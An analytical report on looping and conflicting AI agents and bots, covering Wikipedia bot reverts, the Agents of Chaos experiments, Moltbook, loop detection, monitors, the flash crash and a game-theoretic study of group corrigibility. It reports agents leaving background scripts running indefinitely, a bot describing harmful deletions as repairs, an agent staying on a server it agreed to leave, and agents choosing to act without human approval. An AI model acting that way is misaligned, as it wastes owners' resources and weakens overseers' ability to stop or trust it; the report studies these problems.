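DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot under the usual definition, although both bots were running the same code and each edit was correct when the bot made it. Any disagreement was between the two editors, and they may only have been following a style guide that had changed.

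Repairs to such detours and to links between language editions made up 95.8% of the bot-on-bot reverts in articles. Of all 561,936 reverts, 93.9% were not reverted in return, and the median revert came 62 days after the original edit. In the largest single episode, a planned clean-up in March 2013, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in about three weeks because a central database had made the links redundant. Its operator had obtained permission beforehand.

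Even back-and-forth reverts were mostly routine. Geiger and Halfaker isolated the cases where two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page within 180 days. Of these roughly 30,600 reverts, only 3,007 were known fights, were labelled as reverts by the bots, or could not be classified. That is about a tenth of the group and 0.5% of all bot-on-bot reverts in articles. The researchers' most cautious estimate of real conflict is no more than 4%.

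These percentages include the clean-up after 2012, so they look better than they would for the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. About 41% of the reverts on the English Wikipedia happened in 2013 alone, and most of those were presumably routine. The classification also depends largely on the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits. These can be wrong, although the researchers checked random samples against the edits themselves. Both researchers were longstanding Wikipedians, and one worked for the foundation that runs the site, which helped them interpret the records but also gave them some stake in the answer. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and believed that the conflict had since ended.

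A few fights were real, and they had quite different causes.

| Bots | What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrescoBot and Mathbot | One shortened links that the other kept writing out in full | 41 reverts over two and a half years | Somebody raised it, and a developer changed the code |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II delete references it was supposed to repair | 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days | The developer switched the bot off and fixed it |
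| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator changed the instructions for one bot and forgot the other | A short time | RussBot's developer noticed and corrected the instructions |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Two groups of editors wanted different things from the same lists | Not stated | After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed to keep separate lists |

The slowest fight probably lasted so long because it did little harm. Readers saw the same link whichever bot had edited last, so they had no reason to complain. CyberBot II did real damage by deleting references, but it kept describing its edits as rescuing sources, which hid the damage. Several editors had to look at the pages and tell the developer.

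If each bot could have made the same change to a page only three times, there would have been at most 90 reverts instead of 396. But once one bot reached its limit, the other's version would have stayed. If AnomieBOT had reached its limit first, the articles would have kept their broken references until a person found them. The argument over Mathbot's lists also needed people, because no limit on edits could settle which group of editors should get its way.

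None of these bots gained anything from another's failure, so they were not competing in the way trained rivals would. They were also fairly closely supervised. A committee has to approve each bot that edits articles, and any administrator can block one that misbehaves. This supervision dealt quickly with the faults people noticed, but it did not lead anyone to examine FrescoBot and Mathbot.

### Two assistants with orders to keep talking

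The agents in *Agents of Chaos* are much closer to current products. Six assistants ran day and night on their own virtual machines, each with email, files and access to a chat server. They used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to such tools and lets it schedule tasks. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the assistants fail. The setting was a live laboratory rather than a business, but the public uses the same software.

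The study's work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents kept answering each other until their owner, who had the authority to stop the exchange, panicked and took one of them down. The owner had not realized that a person was stepping in every few messages and prompting the agents to write more.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop. In four attempts, somebody who did not own the agents gave the orders:

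- **Watching files.** Ash, one of the agents, had to check for recently changed files until nothing was changing. It found one, waited about three minutes and stopped.
- **Watching a file that each check alters.** Ash had to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring. It started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the set-up was complete.
- **Comparing notes.** Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare the two. After about six minutes, it worked out the mistake and ended the conversation.
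- **Relaying messages.** Whenever Ash or Flux posted something, the other had to respond with its thoughts and a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The instruction explains much of what happened in the fourth attempt, the one people are likely to quote. Both agents had to answer every message with a question, so neither could stop without disobeying. In the first attempt, the request included a condition for ending the job, and Ash finished promptly. The comparison suggests that these agents could follow an end condition but did not reliably supply one when it was missing.

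Ash and Flux turned the long exchange into a joint project, designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable skill. Because they produced new content, the exchange does not fit the strict definition of a conversational loop. Whether it was progress depends on whether anyone wanted a protocol. No owner had asked for one, and the paper counts the exchange as an example of agents spending resources on unintended tasks.

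The conversation used 60,000 tokens over nine days, or about 6,700 a day. At, say, $10 per million tokens, the whole conversation would have cost 60 cents, so a spending cap set high enough for ordinary work would not have caught it. A limit on the number of turns would have, and so would a rule that a stranger's request expires unless the owner confirms it.

The background processes could keep running after any conversation ended. During the relay, Flux also scheduled a job that would check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. When a researcher asked Ash what would happen if it monitored ten files the way it was monitoring one, it correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to shut down later. Ash then left its two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

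Agents may also lack a way to stop. In another of the study's tests, a researcher pressed Ash with complaints about privacy, and Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it answered each time someone new addressed it, because it could not mute the channel or halt its own processing. Ash had also agreed to leave the server, but it stayed after its owner said the server belonged to Ash and it should remove anyone who wanted it gone.

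*Agents of Chaos* does not estimate how often these events happen. Its researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The agents were also less independent than the nine-day conversation suggests. They rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue goals on their own and usually asked for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may have contributed, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed their set-up. Ash and Flux were cooperating throughout, so their exchange does not show how competing agents behave.

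### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents post. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) analysed about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from its first weeks, in January and February 2026. It found that 28% of comments were spam, 22% were off topic, and 17% were self-promotion. Only about a quarter were substantive or at least relevant.

Those percentages come from 2,000 comments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted into categories. The sample was deliberately uneven, with 25% of its comments sharing distinctive words with the post above them, compared with about 35% on the whole platform. Spam made up 32% to 43% of the comments that shared no distinctive words, which implies about 5% of the others. At these rates, spam would make up between 23% and 29% of all comments on the platform, so the uneven sample probably did not distort the result much.

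The choice of judge matters more. When Claude Opus 4.5 sorted 200 of the same comments, it chose the same category for only 66.5% of them. Some categories, such as self-promotion and spam, are not easy even for a person to tell apart.

Little of this was looping. Most agents varied what they wrote from one post to the next, so a filter for repeated text would have found few of them. They also hardly talked to each other, since only 5% of comments were replies to other comments and the rest responded directly to a post. Those replies seem to have been more relevant, as 27% shared no content words with the comment they answered, compared with 56% for comments on posts. The emptiness of Moltbook therefore came mostly from agents not engaging with what others had written.

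Shekkizhar and Earle also measured what share of the words in each new comment had not yet appeared in the thread. The share was about a third by the fifteenth comment and about a tenth by the thirtieth. Some decline is inevitable in any discussion because common words are used up quickly, so these figures alone do not show that the thirtieth comment was worthless. In one extreme case, an agent commented 1,002 times on a single post.

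They conclude that agents need explicit coordination, such as a shared task or a structure for taking turns, and that without it even a large population of capable agents produces parallel output. This is plausible, but Moltbook gave its agents no common task to fail at. The researchers also could not see the agents' instructions, so they could not tell whether an agent that posted spam was malfunctioning or doing what its owner wanted, such as advertising for free. Without the instructions, it is also hard to tell how far the agents were competing. Some may have been after attention, but nothing on the platform made one agent's gain another's loss, as the price does in a sale.

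Moltbook also probably doesn't show what agents do without people. Owners can tell their agents what to post, although Shekkizhar and Earle call the platform an unsupervised setting. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, the agent Ash published an account of its previous day on Moltbook because its owner had asked for one.

### Missing limits in published code

Counting the places where loops could occur avoids some of the bias in anecdotes, which only cover failures that someone noticed. The July 2026 survey by Hou and colleagues, discussed in the first section, found loops without an effective limit in 47 of 6,549 public projects.

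That is about 0.7% of the projects, but it is not the share of agents that loop. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of the 74 places the scanning program flagged, so it raised few false alarms, but their check does not show how many unlimited loops it missed. The figure could also overstate looping, because a loop without a limit may run thousands of times and end normally each time, since the model usually stops by itself.

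One confirmed example, from a project called bisheng, shows how a programmer can miss such a fault. A function sends a conversation to a language model. If the reply contains a request for a web search, the function adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The code contains a command for leaving a loop, but the command ends only a smaller loop inside the main one, so the function keeps calling the model until a reply contains no search request.

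The bill in such a loop can grow faster than the number of calls, because the model has to read the whole conversation each time. If every pass adds m tokens, the model has read

m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens after n passes. With m = 1,000, ten passes use 55,000 tokens and a hundred use about five million. Ten times as many passes therefore cost about 92 times as much, so an early limit saves far more than a late one.

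The popular tools for building agents already include limits on turns or repetitions, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers leave these limits out, set them badly or attach them to the wrong part of the program. The engineering view is convincing for this kind of loop, since a correctly placed limit would end it without anyone watching. Competition does not cause the fault, which can also occur in a single agent.

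Developers often repeat a story that one loop between agents cost $47,000. The amount is possible. If a model reads 200,000 tokens per call at $5 per million, each call costs $1, and at one call every 20 seconds the bill would reach $47,000 in about eleven days. A bill would show that the money was spent, but the developer would also have to produce the logs to establish that a loop was responsible. Without them, the story is an anecdote and should not be used to estimate the cost or frequency of such failures.

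## Evidence on stopping failures by rule and by human supervision

Many loops in published agent code would end if developers added a working limit. But a limit can end a run days too late, or just before it would have succeeded. Whether rules are enough depends on how well they detect a run that is making no progress, and on what happens to the task after the run stops.

### Why no program can detect every endless run

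The *halting problem* asks for a general method that can tell whether any given program will ever finish. A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that there is no such method. Suppose a program H(p, x) always gave the right answer about whether program p finishes when it runs on input x. A programmer could then write a program D, which takes another program p as its input and does the opposite of what H predicts:

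- If H(p, p) answers "finishes", D runs forever.
- If H(p, p) answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will finish, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The proof rules out a test that works for every program, but some tests work for many programs, including the scanner that Hou and colleagues built. To see what the scanner had missed, they had GPT-5.5 look for unlimited loops in the 264 projects where the scanner had found at least one suspicious loop. Reviewers checked 239 places that only GPT-5.5 had flagged and confirmed seven loops beyond the scanner's 68. GPT-5.5 was a poor substitute for the scanner, finding only 23 of those 68 when it read the code file by file and 50 when it worked as a coding agent.

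A developer who can't predict whether a run will end can force it to end by capping the number of turns. If an agent may take at most N turns and each turn costs at most c, the run costs at most Nc. This guarantee covers only the part of the program that is capped. If a capped agent sits inside an outer loop that has no cap, each call will end, but the loop may keep making calls forever.

Limits on nested loops also multiply. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) gives 25 steps as the default limit in LangGraph, a popular tool for building agents. If three nested layers can each run 25 times, the innermost can run 25³ = 15,625 times without exceeding any limit. Hou and colleagues recommend that such tools set default budgets for the whole repeated path.

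### Slow progress and no progress

A limit on turns, time or money measures only what a run has used. Suppose a task is possible and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, whatever happened before. A limit of N attempts then ends a share

0.95^N

of these runs before they succeed. With 20 attempts that is 36%, with 60 it is about 5%, and with 90 it is about 1%. Raising the limit from 20 to 90 would rescue about 35 of every 100 possible tasks, but it would also make every impossible task cost 4.5 times as much.

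Before the limit, both kinds of run produce the same record, a list of failures. If half of all tasks are impossible, the chance that a task is impossible after 20 failures is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.74.

About a quarter of the runs that have failed 20 times could therefore still succeed.

Checking for repeated states uses more of the available evidence. If a program's next step depends only on its current state, a single repeated state proves that it will loop forever. Agents based on language models rarely meet this condition, because their context grows with every message, chance affects their choice of words, and the files and websites they use can change. Engineers therefore check only part of the state, such as recent actions or the contents of a file, and a repeat suggests a loop but doesn't prove one. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses rules to detect five patterns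 of this kind, according to Khan and Khan.

A progress measure can help where repetition is misleading, but somebody has to find one that suits the task.

### Two agents and one settings file

Suppose two agents maintain a website's settings file. Some users complained about slow pages, so an employee told agent A to keep the request time limit below 10 seconds. Other users could not finish uploading large files, so another employee told agent B to keep it above 30 seconds. The limit starts at 20 seconds. Agent A changes it to 5, B changes it to 45, A changes it back to 5, and so on. Each change costs 10 cents.

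| Stopping rule | Ends the loop after | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 changes per agent | 100 changes | $10.00 | The setting depends on who changed it last |
| The same version of the file appears for the third time | 5 changes | $0.50 | A note of the time of each change would make every version different |
| The number of satisfied instructions has not risen for six changes | 7 changes | $0.70 | Somebody has to write a test for each instruction |

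At first, neither instruction is satisfied. After the first change, exactly one is satisfied at any time, so the highest number satisfied so far stays at one. The check has to read the shared file, since agent A's log would contain only successful repairs.

None of these rules can produce the right setting, because no number is both below 10 and above 30. Someone who knew about both complaints might realise that separate time limits for pages and uploads would satisfy everyone. An agent that had seen both instructions could suggest this too, but in this example each agent has seen only its own.

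### A monitor that tries to rescue the run

Khan and Khan tested whether a monitor could help an agent recover instead of ending its run. The agent, a small open model called Gemma 4 E4B, worked in six steps on tasks such as explaining the liar paradox, planning a start-up and choosing a database. After every second step, a separate call to the same model read the agent's latest steps, labelled them as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, and wrote advice if needed. The system added this advice to the agent's context.

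In two sessions on the liar paradox, repetition fell by 52% and 62%. The researchers measured repetition by comparing the words in consecutive steps:

J = (distinct words in both steps) / (distinct words in either step).

In the first set of results, the average fell from 0.367 to 0.176. The monitor took about 11% of the total running time, so it saves time overall only if it shortens the agent's work by more than 11%.

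The large reduction on the liar paradox did not extend to the whole set of tasks in the larger test, which covered six tasks with three runs per task for each set-up. The researchers reported effects as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. The monitor's average effect was 0.014 on repetition and 0.047 on quality.

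Khan and Khan also built a cheaper detector, called a *probe*, that uses the model's internal activity. As the model writes, each of its 42 layers produces a list of 2,560 numbers for every token. The probe averages the lists from layer 28 over the last ten tokens and calculates

P(degraded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ + b)),

where φ is the averaged list, and w and b are weights learned from examples. The system intervenes if the result is above 0.55. The researchers measured no extra running time, because the model produces these numbers anyway.

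The probe's best detection score was 0.840, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen degraded step higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 84% of the time. But the researchers had only 35 labelled steps, ten of them degraded, and they reported the best of four layers. The other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. The labels also came from the language-model monitor, so the probe had learned to reproduce that monitor's labels. In a later batch, only three of 32 steps were labelled degraded, too few to calculate the score.

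The probe improved quality by an average of 0.471 across the six tasks, but it had been trained on some of them, and the model graded its own work. Runs in which a monitor never intervened sometimes scored better than runs without a monitor, which suggests that chance variation or biased grading had a large effect.

Khan and Khan conclude that monitors help most with open-ended tasks and those prone to loops, and may harm structured tasks such as choosing a database. Their results for individual tasks don't support this. Averaged by group, the language-model monitor's effect on quality is about −0.06 for loop-prone tasks and −0.03 for structured ones, both close to zero. The probe's averages are 0.61 and 0.37, so it appeared to help with both. Khan and Khan describe their work as a feasibility study, and its evidence is too limited for deciding where to use these monitors.

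### Getting out of a deadlock

Ending a run limits the waste but leaves the task undone. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) tested a way to continue the run instead. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tried to arrange a sales meeting with a simulated executive, called the Gatekeeper. Fixed rules decided whether the Gatekeeper accepted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its replies.

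In 15 of the 30 runs, the Gatekeeper eventually demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement. Their instructions forbade this, so the runs deadlocked. A simple detector looked for a Gatekeeper reply that contained the link after a message from the agents that did not repeat it. It identified the deadlock in all 15 runs, but the researchers had written it for this demand.

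In five runs, the system then erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message of 394 characters. All five obtained the meeting, while none of the five runs without this recovery step did. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten runs succeed, and only two separate the groups completely. If the recovery step made no difference, a result this extreme would therefore have a probability of about 0.8%.

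The comparison is weaker than this figure suggests, because the runs without the recovery step ended as soon as the detector fired and had no further chance to succeed. The researchers also knew the Gatekeeper's rules and wrote the fixed message to satisfy them. Erasing the agents' record could not have caused the success, because the message did not depend on what the agents remembered, and the Gatekeeper kept its own memory.

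In the remaining five deadlocked runs, the model had to write the recovery message itself. All five drafts failed an automatic check for required wording, although a monitor using the same model had approved four of them. The system sent the fixed message instead, and it worked every time. The check was stricter than the Gatekeeper, so some of the model's drafts might also have succeeded. Still, the monitor's approvals illustrate the risk of having a model review output from the same model. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from a different family.

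The other 15 runs used a Gatekeeper that could accept an offer immediately if the agents presented it in the right way. Three runs succeeded, all with the first message. In the other 12, the agents kept making polite but unsuitable offers until a loop detector stopped them at the fourth turn. The detector limited each unsuccessful run to between 24 and 33 model calls, but it couldn't generate a better offer. The fixed message could resolve the deadlocked runs only because its designers already knew what the Gatekeeper would accept.

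### The five-second pause in the flash crash

A rule can also act before people have time to understand the problem. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, distinguishes two crises, one in individual shares and one in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

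A fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts in an already falling market. It was meant to sell 75,000 contracts and had sold about 35,000, worth about $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m., according to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. This created a large volume of trading, but too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

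In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the price fell by more than 5%. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, which ran the exchange, said that the price dropped the last 12.75 points in about half a second as traders sold 1,100 contracts. An automatic rule called Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. No person could have read the prices, understood the pattern and halted the market in that half-second.

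The pause left existing orders in place. According to FIA, a futures industry association, it gave traders time to submit new orders that the exchange could match against the waiting sell orders. Prices then stabilised and rose. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with allowing the market to recover. CME had an interest in defending its own safeguard, and a single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. Still, the timing and mechanism make the explanation plausible.

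The pause under the exchange's rule stopped the fall in one market but did not restore normal trading everywhere. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, and that the second crisis began at about 2:45. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that there were still far fewer orders waiting near the current price than before.

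The length of the pause was also a matter of judgement. Members of a government advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. People also had to decide what to do about trades at absurd prices, and CME Group called for clear rules, set in advance, on when exchanges should cancel or reprice them.

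The traders in the flash crash were real competitors, and something external had to interrupt their programs' circular trading. The case supports the engineering view of loops, because a simple rule did this faster than a person could have. But people had designed the rule beforehand, and they still had to deal with the consequences.

### What a person can decide

A supervisor can find out which of two conflicting instructions the organisation wants the agents to follow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when the developers, companies and users an agent serves are in conflict, deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, which technical improvements alone cannot settle. The Claude agents that documented their conflict and asked for a human were therefore asking for guidance they could not supply themselves.

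The person needs authority over both instructions, and neither employee in the settings-file example has it. An organisation can settle some conflicts in advance, for example by giving one team control of the file or ranking instructions by importance. Such a rule works without a supervisor until a conflict arises that its writers did not expect.

A person may also know that a goal is no longer worth pursuing. Suppose that success is worth V, its probability is s, and finishing the attempt would cost C. Continuing is worthwhile if

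sV > C.

An agent may be able to estimate s and C, but V can change for reasons outside its records. If an agent has a 50% chance of saving a traveller $100, it makes sense to spend another $5 on the search. If the traveller cancels the trip, V becomes zero and the agent should stop, even if it is close to finding a cheaper ticket. In the flash crash, the exchange could detect that the price was falling too fast, but not whether the fund manager still wanted to sell.

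People and organisations, unlike agents, can also be held responsible by being made to pay compensation, explain themselves in court or give up a licence. This gives them a reason to stop a harmful run, but they can do so only if they have the authority and time. Naming a supervisor who has neither may make it clear whom to blame without reducing the harm.

People can build some of their judgement into a system before it runs. Structured replies kept many sales agents in their roles, and human examples kept the tasks in self-play training varied, without anyone watching each exchange. A supervisor during the run is justified only if they add something that better preparation could not.

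The monitoring and negotiation experiments provide almost no measurements of human intervention. Khan and Khan designed a mode in which a person receives the monitor's alerts and chooses what to do, but they used automatic advice in all their experiments. In the study by Nakatsu and Wang, an operator interrupted three attempts, but the agents' logs from those attempts were not kept, so the number of model calls is unknown and the operator's log is the only record of why the interruptions happened.

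A better experiment would randomly assign comparable stuck runs to an ordinary stopping rule, an automatic recovery step or a human supervisor. It would record how many tasks the agents completed, how much the runs cost and how many minutes the supervisor spent. It should also include runs that are making progress, because a supervisor who rescues stuck agents may interrupt productive ones too.

### How many agents one person can follow

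People can react quickly enough to stop some failures. A supervisor who checked in once a day could have ended the nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos* early enough to prevent most of the waste. But no one could have reacted to the last half-second of the E-Mini's fall. For fast failures, it makes sense to use an automatic pause and then let a person decide what to do, if the pause itself does little harm.

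The number of agents matters as much as their speed. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that agents need human supervision and that people can supervise only "perhaps fewer than ten" of them. He wants large swarms outlawed. He gives no data to support his estimate, and the real number must depend on how often the agents need attention.

A simple calculation shows how much it can vary. Suppose a monitor checks each agent every ten minutes, and the agent is stuck in 1% of these checks. The monitor detects 90% of the stuck agents but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks on healthy ones. The chance of an alert at each check is

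0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

Six checks an hour produce about 0.35 alerts per agent. If a person needs five minutes to investigate each alert, 34 agents would take up the whole hour. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the same person could handle about 105 agents. Davenport's limit of ten would be too low in both cases, but it could be too high if the person had to read every message or spend an hour on each alert.

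The larger problem is that most of the alerts are false. At the original rate, only

0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

of them concern an agent that is really stuck. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong five times out of six may start dismissing alerts without looking. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the workload, but it would probably miss more stuck agents. The calculation also treats the agents as independent, so it does not include the extra work of comparing their records to find a conflict between them.

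*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, for example by accepting its advice without checking or missing a fault because the system gave no warning. Khan and Khan warn that operators may assume an AI agent is making progress because it keeps producing text. This risk is plausible, but their experiments did not measure it in people.

Supervisors can also intervene when nothing is wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner took down an agent after mistaking a person's prompts for a runaway exchange. A good display would have shown who wrote each message. Giving supervisors the record of the shared resource, every agent's instructions and a measure of progress would help them with both kinds of mistake. A good automatic rule would need the same information, so work on rules and on human supervision can overlap.

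### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Human supervision also depends on the agents being *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each member would be corrigible alone.

They build on a simple model from 2017, in which an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average. The agent gains from supervision because the person knows whether the action is good and the agent does not.

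This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the agent believes that the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let β measure how erratic the person's decisions are. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, it is confident enough to act without approval, and if μ is lower, it switches itself off. A more erratic supervisor narrows the range, so poor supervision can weaken an agent's reason to wait for approval.

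Waiting is worse when other agents are involved. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries whose AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. The table shows what one system gets from each choice.

| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for a person | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, this system gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it would accept supervision. If both are running, they do best by both waiting, which gives each of them 6. But if one expects the other to act, it prefers to act too, because acting then gives it 3 and waiting gives it 2. Both can therefore end up acting and getting 3 each, since neither gains by switching alone.

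The outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. If a system expects the other to act with probability q and wait with probability 1 − q, then acting is worth 4 − q and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so waiting is better when q is below two-thirds. In this example, two systems that trust each other only moderately will still wait.

The countries have partly opposed interests, but the problem can also occur when all the agents and the supervisor share the same payoff. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to the group if the effects of the agents' actions add up. A small departure from additivity can change the result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, with σ and β still equal to 1. It would wait if it were alone. But if the other agent is already going to act, and the two actions together bring an extra benefit of 0.15, the first agent's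 action becomes worth 0.55, which is above 0.5, so it acts too.

This theoretical result covers agents that choose once and at the same time. Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models, and they count a group as incorrigible if even one equilibrium has an agent that prefers not to wait. The result shows that a group may resist supervision, not that most groups will. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), covers two-player games in which agents can ask a human for supervision, including one between a defending agent and an adversary.

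A rule that stops every agent at once can keep any one of them from losing out by stopping. In the settings-file example, if agent A stops to ask for a person while B carries on, B's version stays in place. If a request from either agent freezes the file for both, A loses nothing by asking. The same rule would work in the table, since a system that waited would make both wait and would get 6 whatever the other had chosen. The five-second pause in the E-Mini also applied to everyone, so no trader had to stop while its rivals continued. The disadvantage is that one mistaken request would hold up every agent.

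### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

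This part of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed it. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, such as some machinery and medical devices.

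Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action or watch every exchange between agents. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supervisor needs much the same knowledge and authority to resolve a conflict between agents. These requirements do not specify how many agents one person may supervise.

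The safe-state requirement matters for agents that start other programs, because a stop button that ended only the model's turns could have left the background scripts in *Agents of Chaos* running. Stopping an agent halfway through a change could also leave a service unusable, so a safe procedure might have to finish the change or restore the previous version. Two coding agents that override each other's settings on an ordinary website would usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 would not require their owner to arrange these protections.
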